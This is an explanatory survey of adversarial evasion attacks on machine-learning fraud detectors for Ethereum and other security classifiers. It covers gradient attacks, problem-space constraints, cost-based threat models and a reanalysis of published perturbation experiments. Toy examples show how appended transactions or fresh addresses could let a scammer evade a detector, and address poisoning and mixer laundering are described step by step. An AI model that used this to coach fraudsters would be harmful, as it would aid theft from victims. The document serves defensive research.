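# Adversarial evasion of blockchain anomaly detectors and other cybersecurity classifiers

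## Blockchain detectors and the attacks that try to evade them

A blockchain anomaly detector is a program that searches the public records of a cryptocurrency network for accounts, payments and programs that criminals control. Most detectors use a machine-learning model trained on past cases, so criminals have good reason to alter their behaviour until the model classifies it as harmless. Security researchers call such a change, made after the model has been trained, an evasion attack. They also study these attacks in older fields, chiefly malware scanning and network intrusion detection. Large sums are at stake. The security firm Scam Sniffer counted 106,106 victims and $83.85 million in losses in 2025 from a single family of scams, in which victims sign away control of their tokens. Those losses were 83% lower than the year before.

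The difficulty of evasion depends on what the offender can change and how much money or effort each change takes. On a blockchain, the ledger's rules largely determine both.

### How money moves on Ethereum

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no central operator. Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH), has two types of account. A person controls an externally owned account by holding its private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. A contract account has no key and holds a smart contract, a program that runs when a transaction reaches it. According to the project's documentation page *Ethereum accounts*, opening an externally owned account costs nothing, and nobody can change a contract's code once it is on the network. An offender can therefore discard externally owned accounts freely, but has to deploy a new contract to use different code.

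A transaction is a signed instruction from an externally owned account. It names a recipient and an amount, carries a counter that prevents anyone from replaying it, and may include data specifying which contract function to run. The sender pays a fee for the computation used, which is measured in units of gas, at a price that varies with demand. In an example from the documentation page *Transactions*, a plain transfer uses 21,000 gas, so at a price of 200 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit the sender pays 0.0042 ETH, regardless of the amount transferred. Computers called validators then place the transaction in a block. Once the network has finalised that block, reversing it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars. In practice, an offender can therefore add to an account's history but not delete from it.

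*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces scams in which the scammer generates an address whose first and last characters match those of somebody the victim already pays. In one case, the victim had sent a genuine payment of about 120,763 USDC, a token worth one US dollar. The scammer had a contract record a transfer of the same amount in counterfeit USDC, apparently from the victim to the look-alike address, so that the address appeared in the victim's transaction history. The victim later sent more than 130,000 real USDC to it. Another account sent the look-alike address 0.02 ETH for the gas needed to move the stolen USDC. The look-alike address then exchanged the USDC on Uniswap, a currency exchange that runs as a set of smart contracts, and forwarded about 56 ETH to a further address.

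The thief still has to turn the ether into spendable money without being traced. The usual next step is a mixer, a contract that pools deposits of equal size and lets each depositor withdraw to a fresh address. In another theft in the study, the scammer converted stolen tokens into 286.823 ETH, added 13.4 ETH from an exchange service to make a round 300, and paid the total into the mixer Tornado Cash. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into preparation, mixing and disposal. Deposits and withdrawals are public, so anyone can follow the money up to the mixer and follow a withdrawal onwards to an exchange or another blockchain. The mixer hides only which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

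So the thief leaves a long trail of the kind that detectors analyze: a counterfeit transfer, a large payment from a stranger, a small top-up for gas, a swap and a quick exit.

### What detectors read and how they decide

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), sorts fraud detectors by their input. Many use transaction records, which engineers summarise in a table with one row per account and one column per feature (a measured quantity, such as the mean value of the account's transfers). Others use the graph, in which accounts are nodes and payments are links. Some add data from outside the blockchain, such as social media posts. A separate line of work analyses smart contracts, often from their bytecode, the compiled form that the network runs, because a contract's author may never publish the source code.

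A decision tree sorts the accounts in a table using a series of threshold questions, such as whether an account received more than a certain amount from more than a certain number of senders. A random forest trains many trees on varied samples of the data and combines their answers. Gradient boosting, the method behind the widely used LightGBM and XGBoost programs, adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the most similar accounts in its training data and assigns the label that most of them carry. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network stacks many such weighted sums with simple non-linear steps between them, and training adjusts the weights until the output matches the known labels.

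A graph neural network (GNN) extends this to the account graph. For each account, the network combines the neighbours' features by averaging, adding or a learned weighting, then merges the result with the account's own features. A second round brings in the neighbours' neighbours. The classification depends partly on accounts that the suspect does not own, which limits what the suspect can rewrite. Attackers can also exploit this dependence, because anyone can send a payment to any account.

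Anomaly detectors in the strict sense model ordinary behaviour and flag departures from it, so they need no labelled examples of crime. An isolation forest, for instance, splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate an account from the rest. Unusual accounts tend to take fewer. But an unusual account is not necessarily criminal. *Explain First, Trust Later* (Watson, 2025) describes a Bitcoin wallet, flagged by a graph-based detector, that had taken part in two transactions, receiving about 5,160 bitcoin and sending on the same amount. The dataset lists the wallet's true class as unknown, and the pattern is consistent with either laundering or a company moving its reserves.

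The one-class support vector machine, another standard anomaly detection method, draws a boundary around a single class of examples, usually the normal ones. In *Who Are the Phishers?*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) instead drew the boundary around known phishing accounts and treated all other accounts as outliers. Their detector found fewer than half of the phishing accounts when given eight simple statistics on timing and amounts, but 89% when given features learned from the transaction graph.

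*Beyond Node Attributes* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a good detector needs the graph. It tested six types of model, three on tables and three on graphs, over the same 2,763 Ethereum accounts, first with 14 account features and then with 12 more that only count and sum each account's incoming and outgoing links. The added features helped every model. With them, an ordinary random forest caught 97% of phishing accounts and wrongly flagged 0.9% of normal ones, a lower false-alarm rate than any of the GNNs had. Most of the forest's gain came from one quantity, a sum over incoming transfers.

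That is convenient for the defender and potentially for the attacker, who may need to change only a few numbers. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could do so. Tran and colleagues reshuffled a fixed snapshot of accounts twenty times, and none of the account holders was trying to evade the six models.

### Two meanings of "blockchain-based" detection

The phrase "blockchain-based fraud detection" is used for two kinds of system. The detectors described so far look for crime on a blockchain. Others look for fraud elsewhere, such as in a company's invoices, and use a blockchain to store their results. A secure blockchain is little evidence that either kind of detector is secure.

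Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, built a system of the second type because a finance director with access to the audit logs can approve a fraudulent payment and delete the warning. When an employee requests a payment, a LightGBM model on an ordinary server computes a fraud score and identifies the five features that contributed most to it. The server writes the request, the score and the explanation to a smart contract, where nobody can quietly remove them afterwards. The contract releases the money only after a manager and the finance department have recorded their approvals. Wang simulated a manager who approves five payments, worth $50,000 in total, to a vendor the manager controls. The model scored all five above 0.85, and the scores stayed on the ledger, where auditors could find them.

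In the demonstration, the model gives the right answer. But a manager who knew roughly which features matter could word, time and size the requests so that each scored 0.1. The ledger would then preserve five authentic low scores, and an auditor who trusted the record would be worse informed than one who never saw it. Wang acknowledges that the stored record does not guarantee that the server computed the score honestly, a problem that secure hardware or several independent servers could reduce. Wang also acknowledges not testing the model against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause a misclassification. Secure hardware does not help against these, because the correct model has run correctly on a misleading input. Allen and colleagues make the same distinction for oracles, the components that fetch outside data for blockchain programs. An oracle can guarantee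 which source the data came from, but not that the source was right.

### The recipe from image classification

Evasion changes the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself, whereas poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

Most of the mathematics of evasion comes from work on image classifiers. Let *x* be the list of input values, *y* the true label, *f* the model and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the truth. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

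maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition on the right limits the change in each value to at most ε. When ε is small, a person cannot tell an altered photograph from the original.

The fast gradient sign method solves this approximately in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each input value the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and then moves every value the full distance ε in that direction:

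x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Suppose a toy detector scores an account as 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c* and flags high scores. With ε = 0.1, the method lowers *a*, raises *b* and lowers *c*, each by 0.1. Each change is small, but all three lower the score, for a total drop of 0.35. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back within the permitted distance if it goes outside. It takes more computation but usually finds stronger attacks, because on a curved loss surface the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide for a single long step.

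The formula does not restrict *a*, *b* and *c* to values that a real account could have. The new values may break a validity constraint, such as the rule that a total must equal the sum of its parts, or may be values that no possible set of transactions would produce.

The method also assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack). In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or a substitute model trained on similar data, and hopes that inputs that fool the substitute will also fool the original. Substitutes are important in fraud detection because many detectors are built from decision trees. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method usually leaves the input unchanged. The attacker must either search by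 trial and error or work out the changes on a smoother model.

A substitute model is unusually easy to build for a blockchain detector because an attacker can download the same ledger as the defender, whereas a bank's transaction records are private. Some labels are public too. Wu and colleagues took theirs from two open websites that list reported scam addresses.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

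An invented example shows how researchers score detectors and attacks. Of 100,000 accounts, 100 belong to phishers. A detector examines all the accounts, then examines them again after the phishers change their behaviour. The last column shows results for a useless detector that never flags anything.

| | Before the attack | After the attack | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing accounts flagged | 90 | 45 | 0 |
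| Phishing accounts missed | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Harmless accounts passed | 99,840 | 99,840 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 99.93% | 99.89% | 99.90% |
| Recall | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| Precision | 60% | 43% | undefined |

Recall is the share of malicious accounts that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100 before the attack. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, here 90 out of 150. The attack success rate is the share of malicious accounts flagged before the attack that the detector misses afterwards. Here it misses 45 of those 90, so the rate is 50%.

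The attack lets half of the phishers that the detector had caught go undetected, but it lowers accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, by less than 0.05 percentage points. The drop is small because accuracy depends mostly on the harmless cases when fraud is rare. After the attack, the detector is slightly less accurate than one that never flags anything.

Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common fraud is in the test data. Tran and colleagues' random forest reached 98.9% precision on a test set in which 44% of accounts were phishing accounts. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same in a population where one account in a thousand is a phisher, it would flag about 97 phishers and 870 innocent accounts in every 100,000, a precision of about 10%. The real proportion of phishers may be lower still. Wu and colleagues had 1,259 labelled phishing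 addresses among more than 500 million, yet tested their detector on equal numbers of phishing and other accounts. When Wang varied the fraud rate, precision fell from 0.91 with 5% of payments fraudulent to 0.71 with 0.1% fraudulent.

These figures also depend on the score at which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids depending on any one threshold by plotting precision against recall across all of them. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of fraud in the data. On a public set of card payments in which 0.17% are fraudulent, guessing would score about 0.002, and Wang's model scored 0.974. This score measures how well the model ranks the frauds already in the dataset, which were committed by people who had never tried to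 fool it.

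## How attacks on structured data differ from attacks on images, in theory

The fast gradient sign method treats a model's input as a list of numbers that the attacker can set directly. This is nearly true for a photograph, because the numbers are the pixels. An offender on Ethereum can change an average in the detector's table only by sending transactions, from which the detector computes a new average. Pierazzi and co-authors developed the standard theory of this difference, and *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) presents its extended version.

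### The feature mapping

Let *z* be a real object, such as an account with its transaction history, a program or an image. The set of all such objects is the problem space, Z. The detector's software turns *z* into a list of feature values, *x*, which is a point in the feature space, X. The fixed procedure that does this is the feature mapping:

φ: Z → X, with φ(z) = x

The attacker changes *z*, but the model receives only φ(z).

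To reuse the methods from image classification, an attacker would compute the ideal feature values and then invert the mapping φ to find an object that has them. This usually fails because φ is not invertible. Suppose a detector records only the number and the mean of an account's incoming transfers. Four transfers of 2 ETH give the same two values as transfers of 1, 1, 3 and 3 ETH, so the values do not identify a single history. Other values, such as a count of 4.5, match no possible history. φ is usually not differentiable either, because an attacker can add only whole transactions to an account or whole instructions to a program, so there is no gradient to follow.

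Image mappings are differentiable but not perfectly invertible, since a calculated pixel value may be fractional or fall outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. Rounding, however, produces a real picture very close to the calculated one. Programs can't be corrected this way. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) argues that a gradient attack on malware produces only an "adversarial PE feature" (PE is the Windows format for executable files), which need not correspond to any working program. Even if the attacker finds a matching program, the detector may still flag it.

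The attacker may not know φ. As Ling and colleagues point out, a defender can describe the same program by its bytes, readable strings, file header or calls to the operating system. Blockchain detectors also vary in the features they use. An attacker can read every *z* on the public ledger, but the defender chooses which features to compute from it.

Attackers therefore search among real changes. Cortellazzi and colleagues distinguish two main strategies. In a problem-driven search, the attacker starts with random changes to the object and uses the detector's responses to decide which ones to pursue. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker works out which features to shift and in which direction, then uses an approximate inverse of φ to pick real changes that have roughly that effect.

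### Four constraints on a real change

Let T be a sequence of changes to the real object z, so that T(z) is the altered version. Cortellazzi and colleagues place four constraints on T. The last column of the table below applies their definitions to an Ethereum account.

| Constraint | In symbols | Image | Program | Ethereum account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: the attacker can make the change | T ∈ 𝒯 | Set any pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255 | Append bytes, or transplant code from a harmless program | Send or receive further transactions |
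| Preserved semantics: the object still does its job | ⟦T(z)⟧^τ = ⟦z⟧^τ for every test τ in Υ | The picture keeps its true class | The malware still does its damage | The stolen money still reaches the thief |
| Plausibility: a person would accept the object as genuine | π(T(z)) = 1 for every check π in Π | Viewers notice nothing | The program installs and starts, and its code looks ordinary | The payments do not look staged to an investigator |
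| Robustness to preprocessing: cleaning the data does not undo the change | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A in Λ | The change survives compression | The change survives removal of unused code | The change survives a filter that drops tiny transfers |

The fourth constraint is that an attack must survive the defender's preprocessing. One attack on Windows malware detectors added carefully chosen bytes to the end of the file, where they did not affect the program. A defender can remove this attack by stripping redundant bytes before running the model. Likewise, an Ethereum defender could ignore zero-value transfers when counting an account's payments, so that an attacker could not use them to inflate the count.

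Together the four form the problem-space constraints, Γ, and T(z) ⊨ Γ means that the altered object satisfies all of them. They determine a set of constraints on the feature values, Ω, such as the rule that a count is a whole number. Ω is usually weaker, because some requirements on a real object have no counterpart among the features. Now let *h* be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that a positive value raises the alarm. A problem-space attack is the solution to

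minimise h(φ(T(z))) over T, subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ

### Side-effect features

Suppose the attacker wants to change the features by δ. The real modification that achieves this generally changes other features as well:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η contains the side-effect features. For example, a malware author who adds a call to a library function must also supply valid parameters and import whatever the function depends on, and a detector may count those additions too.

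η need not follow the gradient, so it can raise or lower the score. Its effect depends partly on how far δ has already lowered the score. If δ is the best change that Ω allows, no real attack can reach a lower score, so η can only leave the score unchanged or raise it. If δ takes the score just past the threshold, η may push it back or carry it further into the harmless region. Cortellazzi and colleagues add that attackers generally cannot calculate η in advance, because the same insertion has different side effects in different programs. Calculating η may be easier for a blockchain attacker, because counts and means are simple arithmetic on public data. Anyone who knows the features can compute a transaction's effect before paying for it.

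### When an attack exists

Cortellazzi and colleagues prove one condition that every attack must meet and another that guarantees success. The necessary condition is

∃ δ ⊨ Ω such that h(x + δ) < 0

A real attack, one in the problem space, can exist only if some permitted change to the feature values evades the detector. This is because any successful real attack changes the feature values, and that change is itself permitted in feature space.

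This means that failing to find an attack in feature space, which takes little compute to search, can be strong evidence of safety, but only if Ω permits everything a real attacker can do and the search covers all of it. If a gradient method stops after a hundred steps without finding a solution, one may still exist.

The sufficient condition adds a second requirement:

∀ δ ⊨ Ω, ∃ T such that T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ

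That is, for every permitted change to the features, the attacker knows a valid real modification that produces that change and no other. Images come close to meeting this requirement, since an attacker can edit each pixel independently. If the requirement holds for only some features, the attacker can confine the search to those.

The second condition is much stricter than an attack requires, because an attacker needs only one workable modification. Most fraud and malware detectors fall between the two conditions, since evasive feature values exist but the attacker can produce only some of them. The theorems do not settle these cases, so researchers have to test the attack.

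### One account, worked through

A toy detector scores each account as 0.5 × mean + 0.1 × count, where the mean is the average incoming transfer in ETH and the count is the number of incoming transfers. It flags accounts that score above 1.2. An account that has received four transfers averaging 2 ETH scores 1.4. If the mean could be lowered to 1.5 without changing the count, the score would fall to 1.15 and the account would evade detection.

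But four transfers averaging 1.5 ETH add up to 6 ETH, and this account has already received 8. The attacker can only append transfers, and each one raises the count. Adding two transfers of 0.5 ETH lowers the mean to exactly 1.5 but raises the count to 6, which gives a score of 1.35. The lower mean reduces the score by 0.25, but the higher count adds back 0.2. Smaller transfers lower the mean further, as the third and fourth columns show. The last column is for a second detector, discussed below.

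| Transfers appended | Count | Score if each is 0.1 ETH (flag above 1.2) | Score if each is 0 ETH (flag above 1.2) | Second detector, 0.1 ETH each (flag above 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.29 | 1.27 | −0.11 |

As the number of appended transfers grows, the first detector's score falls, then rises once the growing count outweighs the shrinking mean. No number or size of appended transfers can lower the score to 1.2. If the final count is *n*, the account has received at least 8 ETH in total, so its score is at least 4/n + 0.1n. Over whole numbers, that expression is smallest at *n* = 6, where it is about 1.27.

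The necessary condition gives the same answer if Ω includes the right rule. If Ω requires only a positive mean and a whole-number count of at least 4, the paper attack satisfies these rules, and a researcher would record a successful evasion. Adding the rule that mean × count must be at least 8 removes every solution in feature space, which proves that no append-only attack exists.

If the count weight has the opposite sign and the threshold is lowered to 0.4, the account starts with a score of 0.6, and a single transfer of 0.1 ETH reduces it to 0.31. The fall in the mean alone would reduce the score only to 0.41, which would still trigger an alarm. The transfer also raises the count, which lowers the score by another 0.10.

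Both signs are realistic. In the data that Tran and colleagues used, the median phishing account had 11 incoming records and the median normal account had 2, so a simple detector trained on that data would probably treat additional incoming transfers as suspicious. A detector meant to catch single-use laundering wallets might treat an account as less suspicious when it has more of them.

The first detector is also safe only from an offender who must keep using the existing account. A scammer who planned ahead could give each victim a new address, since creating one is free. Each address would then receive a single payment of 2 ETH and score 1.1. The proof above is correct, but it assumes a set 𝒯 that excludes this option.

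### Do constraints make evasion harder?

The rule that entries can be added to a history but never removed prevents the attack on one toy detector and makes the attack on the other almost effortless. Experiments on real data also give mixed results.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks on two network intrusion datasets succeeded about as often as attacks on images, although many researchers had assumed that attacks would work less well where inputs must obey rules. The attack used a program that learned from the data which feature values can occur together, such as which services run over which network protocol, and it made only permitted changes. It caused misclassification more than 95% of the time. When it could change only five randomly chosen features, it still succeeded in about half of cases.

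A year later, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. It describes constrained data as naturally more robust than images and reports that enforcing the rules restored a model's accuracy by 34% in one experiment. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Sheatsley and colleagues kept to the rules throughout the search, whereas the later work crafted adversarial examples and then moved the invalid ones to valid inputs, which can undo the evasion. An attack that obeys the rules from the start is the better test of how much the rules protect a model. However, both works tested feature values that satisfy learned rules, which is a weaker test than sending network traffic that produces those values.

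*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), on attacks against industrial intrusion detectors, credits the problem-space theory with explaining why success rates measured in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. The overestimate follows when the feature-space attacker can do everything a real attacker can and more, but not when the experimenter caps the size of each change, because a real attacker can ignore the cap.

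*The Feature-Space Illusion* (Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy, 2026) simulates an attacker who must produce valid Ethereum transactions. Two or three cheap transactions were often enough to evade the weakest GNN, so structured data is not always harder to attack than images. The difficulty depends on which features the model uses, in which direction each feature shifts its prediction, and which real-world changes affect those features.

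### What a ledger adds

Malware authors can rewrite their own programs, but nobody can erase past transactions from a permanent ledger, so totals and counts over an account's whole history can only grow. Means, ratios and typical waiting times can still move in either direction, because new transactions dilute the old ones. A defender could exploit this with a monotonic classifier, whose score can only rise as the attacker adds to the input. Replacing the mean with the total received would make the first toy detector monotonic. However, this kind of classifier may be much less accurate. Cortellazzi and colleagues cite a test on Windows malware in which monotonic classifiers raised many false alarms and lowered the detection rate by 13% on average. On a ledger, they would also tend to rate any busy, long-lived account as increasingly suspicious.

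Anyone can send to any address, so the attacker can partly control the suspicious account's incoming features by paying it from a second account. But the attacker cannot refuse payments from others. Suppose the account has just evaded the second toy detector with a score of 0.31 when another victim sends 5 ETH. The mean rises to about 2.18, the count to 6 and the score to 0.49, and the detector flags the account again. The attacker may therefore have to adjust an account repeatedly while it receives stolen money, whereas a photograph does not change after it has been altered.

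The fee for each step is small. In the earlier example it was 0.0042 ETH, or about 0.05% of the 8 ETH in the toy account. If the attacker owns both accounts, they also keep the 0.1 ETH transferred. However, the transfer creates a permanent public link between the accounts, which a graph-based detector can use.

### Images compared with tables, graphs and programs

Limiting the distance between an original image and its altered version keeps the picture in its true class and keeps a viewer from noticing the change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, explains why this does not carry over to tables. Changing a loan applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single entry but changes the credit risk, so a rejection may be correct. A small rise in stated income may leave the risk unchanged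 but clash with the applicant's declared expenses. In a table, the nearest equivalent to an invisible change is one that stays consistent with whatever an auditor or an automated rule would check.

Graph researchers usually limit the number of changes an attack can make, rather than the distance between the original and altered inputs. The attack searches within that limit for the altered graph that most increases the model's loss. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that many of these attacks assume the adversary can rewrite arbitrary links, which a real adversary may not be able to do. A launderer can add payments from their own accounts, but cannot make two strangers pay each other.

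Pixel values can change in very small steps, whereas many other inputs are discrete. A payment may come from an Android phone or an iPhone, for example, with no value in between. Most graph attacks also treat a link as either present or absent. This does not suit payment data, because one account can pay another many times, in different amounts and at different times. The standard attacks use a matrix that records at most one link per pair of accounts. *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*, which studies models that detect money laundering, argues that such a matrix cannot represent repeated payments. Yet an offender who can add payments but not delete them may find it most natural to pay an existing partner again.

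Features in structured data are often linked by definition, as a total is to its parts. A single blockchain payment changes both the sender's outgoing features and the recipient's incoming features, and in a GNN it also changes the messages passed to their neighbours.

Attackers also have more control over some features of structured data than others. An image attacker can alter every pixel, but a loan applicant cannot change a date of birth. Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of round-trip time on a network, which the sender does not control. Malware writers control the entire file, but according to Ling and colleagues, the altered file must keep a valid format, still run and still do its malicious work.

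Researchers disagree about what an adversarial change must preserve in fraud data. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) drops the requirement, used for images, that an adversarial example keep its original true class. It requires only that the attacker can make the change and still achieve the goal within budget. This suits fraud better, because a thief who must pay a little extra or steal a different amount has still committed theft.

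### Distance, cost and profit

Early work on evasion measured attacks by their cost to the attacker. After researchers discovered adversarial examples in image models, most switched to measuring the mathematical distance between the original and altered inputs. Kireev and colleagues argue for returning to cost for tabular data.

It is unclear whether changing a $200 payment to $201 counts as imperceptible, but this hardly matters to a fraudster whose payment has triggered an alarm, because they may be happy to try $2,000. Distance also depends on units, since a change of 0.1 ETH is also a change of 100 million gwei. Rescaling all the features to a common range removes that problem, but it treats one extra transaction as equivalent to a certain amount of ether, which doesn't match the trade-offs attackers face.

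Their replacement keeps the image attacker's objective and changes the limit:

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of turning *x* into *x*′, measured in money if possible, and *ε* is the attacker's budget. Unlike a distance, this cost can differ from the cost of turning *x*′ back into *x*. On a ledger, for example, an attacker can raise an account's transaction count by one for a fee but cannot lower it.

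A fixed budget still ignores the proceeds. Kireev and colleagues therefore define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker proceeds only if the profit reaches some minimum τ:

g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the attack does not change the gain, this is equivalent to giving each case its own budget of g(x) − τ. A phisher who stands to gain 8 ETH can afford many more disguising transactions than one who stands to gain 0.01 ETH.

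The choice of limit greatly affects the results. Kireev and colleagues modelled operators of Twitter bots who could buy older accounts, likes and retweets to make their bots look human. With a budget of $1,000 per account, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, averaged over three types of model. That fell to 22% when the attack also had to break even. In a set of about 600,000 payments, where the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device, the average successful attack made a profit of roughly $10 to $125, depending on the model.

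The limit also matters to the defender. Kireev and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples so that it resists similar attacks. On home-loan data, training against an attacker with a single fixed budget sometimes increased the profit of one who chose targets by value.

Cost has its own weaknesses. Defenders rarely know what offenders pay, although Kireev and colleagues note that a reliable lower bound is enough. Their experiments also price each feature separately and avoid features that depend on one another. That would not work for the toy account, where one transfer changes both the mean and the count for a single fee. Ling and colleagues' definition of a problem-space attack fits a ledger better, because it attaches the cost to the real object:

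minimise cost(z, z′) subject to f(φ(z′)) ≠ y

Measuring changes by distance still has advantages. It doesn't require a price for each change, it lets researchers compare models on the same terms, and it works with fast gradient methods. Kireev and colleagues' search, by contrast, can query the model thousands of times for one example. This makes adversarial training slow, so they used an approximate, gradient-based version for training.

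Some researchers adapt distance measures instead of abandoning them. Sheatsley and colleagues count how many features the attacker changes, which at least reflects the attacker's limited control. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) keeps straight-line distance but accepts only feature values that satisfy certain rules.

Rules of this kind exclude impossible changes, but a distance cap can still exclude possible ones. Suppose the change in each feature of the second toy detector is capped at 0.5. Lowering the mean by 0.4 without changing the count stays within the cap and evades the detector, but no appended transfer can do it. The real attack, one transfer of 0.1 ETH, raises the count by 1, which exceeds the cap. A test that enforced both the cap and the ledger's rules would find no attack and pass the detector as robust, although anyone could evade it for 0.0042 ETH.

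## Experiments that change single values in Ethereum transaction records

The easiest way to test a detector is to edit a recorded transaction and run the model again. This requires no payments, and a short script can alter thousands of records. *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (Ahod Alghuried and David Mohaisen, 2024) applies this method to Ethereum phishing detectors. A longer version, *Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations* (Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues, 2025), adds fuller results and a defence. The detectors in both versions classify transactions rather than whole accounts, so each row of data is one payment or contract call.

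The first dataset has 23,472 transactions, of which 7,483 are labelled phishing and the rest harmless. Each row records the time, block height (the block's position in the chain), sender, receiver, value and any attached data. The second dataset, which also records gas, has 71,250 transactions, of which 57,000 are harmless, 11,143 are scams, 3,106 are phishing and one is a fake coin offering. The researchers trained a random forest, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each dataset, setting aside a fifth of the rows for testing.

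### One field at a time

On the first dataset, the researchers moved timestamps forward, swapped senders or receivers for other addresses in the data, and raised transaction values in two ways. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy, then phishing recall.

| Change | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8%, 100% | 98.4%, 100% | 94.5%, 100% |
| Timestamp, 5 minutes later | 97.9%, 97% | 97.3%, 97% | 93.4%, 96% |
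| Timestamp, 1 hour later | 97.3%, 94% | 96.3%, 94% | 90.0%, 84% |
| Timestamp, 1 day later | 95%, 86% | 94.5%, 88% | 83.4%, 62% |
| Different sender in every row | 87%, 60% | 92%, 79% | 85%, 67% |
| Different receiver in every row | 84%, 51% | 93%, 83% | 93%, 93% |
| Value, random percentage change | 99%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 96%, 98% |
| Value, uniform change | 69%, 2% | 69%, 2% | 96%, 98% |

Because 68.1% of the records are harmless, a program that labelled every record harmless would score 68.1%, almost the same as the 69% in the last row. After the uniform change, the forest labelled only 119 of the 23,472 transactions as phishing. The published table has its harmless and phishing columns swapped, so it appears to show the forest catching every phishing transaction.

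The uniform change to the values did severe damage, while the random change had no effect. Both versions describe the uniform change as a fixed 1%, but a rise of exactly 1% should not do far more damage than a random change of similar size. More likely, the script added the same amount to every record. That would matter if many records have a value of zero, as contract calls often do, because a percentage change leaves zero at zero, whereas adding even a tiny amount can push the record across a decision tree's threshold. Nearest neighbours compares whole records, which may be why the number it flagged fell only from 8,280 to 8,279.

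No classifier was the most robust to every change. The random forest was the most robust of the three to a one-day delay and the least robust to a new receiver, while the reverse was true of nearest neighbours. The 2025 paper's conclusion that random forests resist attack better than the other two classifiers holds for timestamps but not for values or addresses.

### The fall from 96% to 1%

The best-known result from these experiments is on the second dataset, where the researchers report that a rule-based attack reduced the forest's phishing detection from 96.34% to 1.31%. The attack altered the addresses and value of phishing transactions, the gas settings of scams, and the value and time of harmless transactions.

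The second figure uses the wrong denominator. After the attack, the forest labelled 187 test transactions as phishing, which is 1.31% of all 14,250, but only 629 of the 14,250 were phishing. The paper also lists how many transactions of each class received each label, which is enough to calculate the correct figures.

| Phishing transactions in the test set (629) | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
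|---|---|---|---|
| Recall before the attack | 96% | 97% | 41% |
| Published figure after the attack | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Still labelled phishing | 187 (30%) | 158 (25%) | 230 (37%) |
| Labelled as scams instead | 117 | 146 | 27 |
| Labelled harmless | 325 (52%) | 325 (52%) | 372 (59%) |

The attack made the two tree models much worse at detecting phishing, but about half of the phishing transactions still raised some kind of alarm. Nearest neighbours had missed most of them before the attack, and its results hardly changed. The same mistake affects the figures for the other classes. The forest's reported fall on scams, from 99.5% to 14%, was actually to about 87%, and a reported drop of 15 percentage points on harmless transactions was actually five errors in 11,431.

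Tests on groups of fields gave a clearer result. When the researchers replaced senders and receivers with random strings that the models had never seen, the accuracy of all three models fell to 80.22%, and they detected no phishing or scams. Harmless transactions make up 80.22% of the test set, so the models had again classified every transaction as harmless.

### A gradient attack on models without gradients

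The researchers also applied the fast gradient sign method to the value, gas limit, gas price and timestamp. They report that phishing recall fell from 96% to 48% for the forest and from 41% to zero for nearest neighbours.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, like decision trees, have no useful gradient, so the attack needs a smoother substitute model. Neither version of the study names the substitute or gives the step size, ε, so nobody could repeat the attack from the description. The results may also depend as much on the size of the changes as on their direction.

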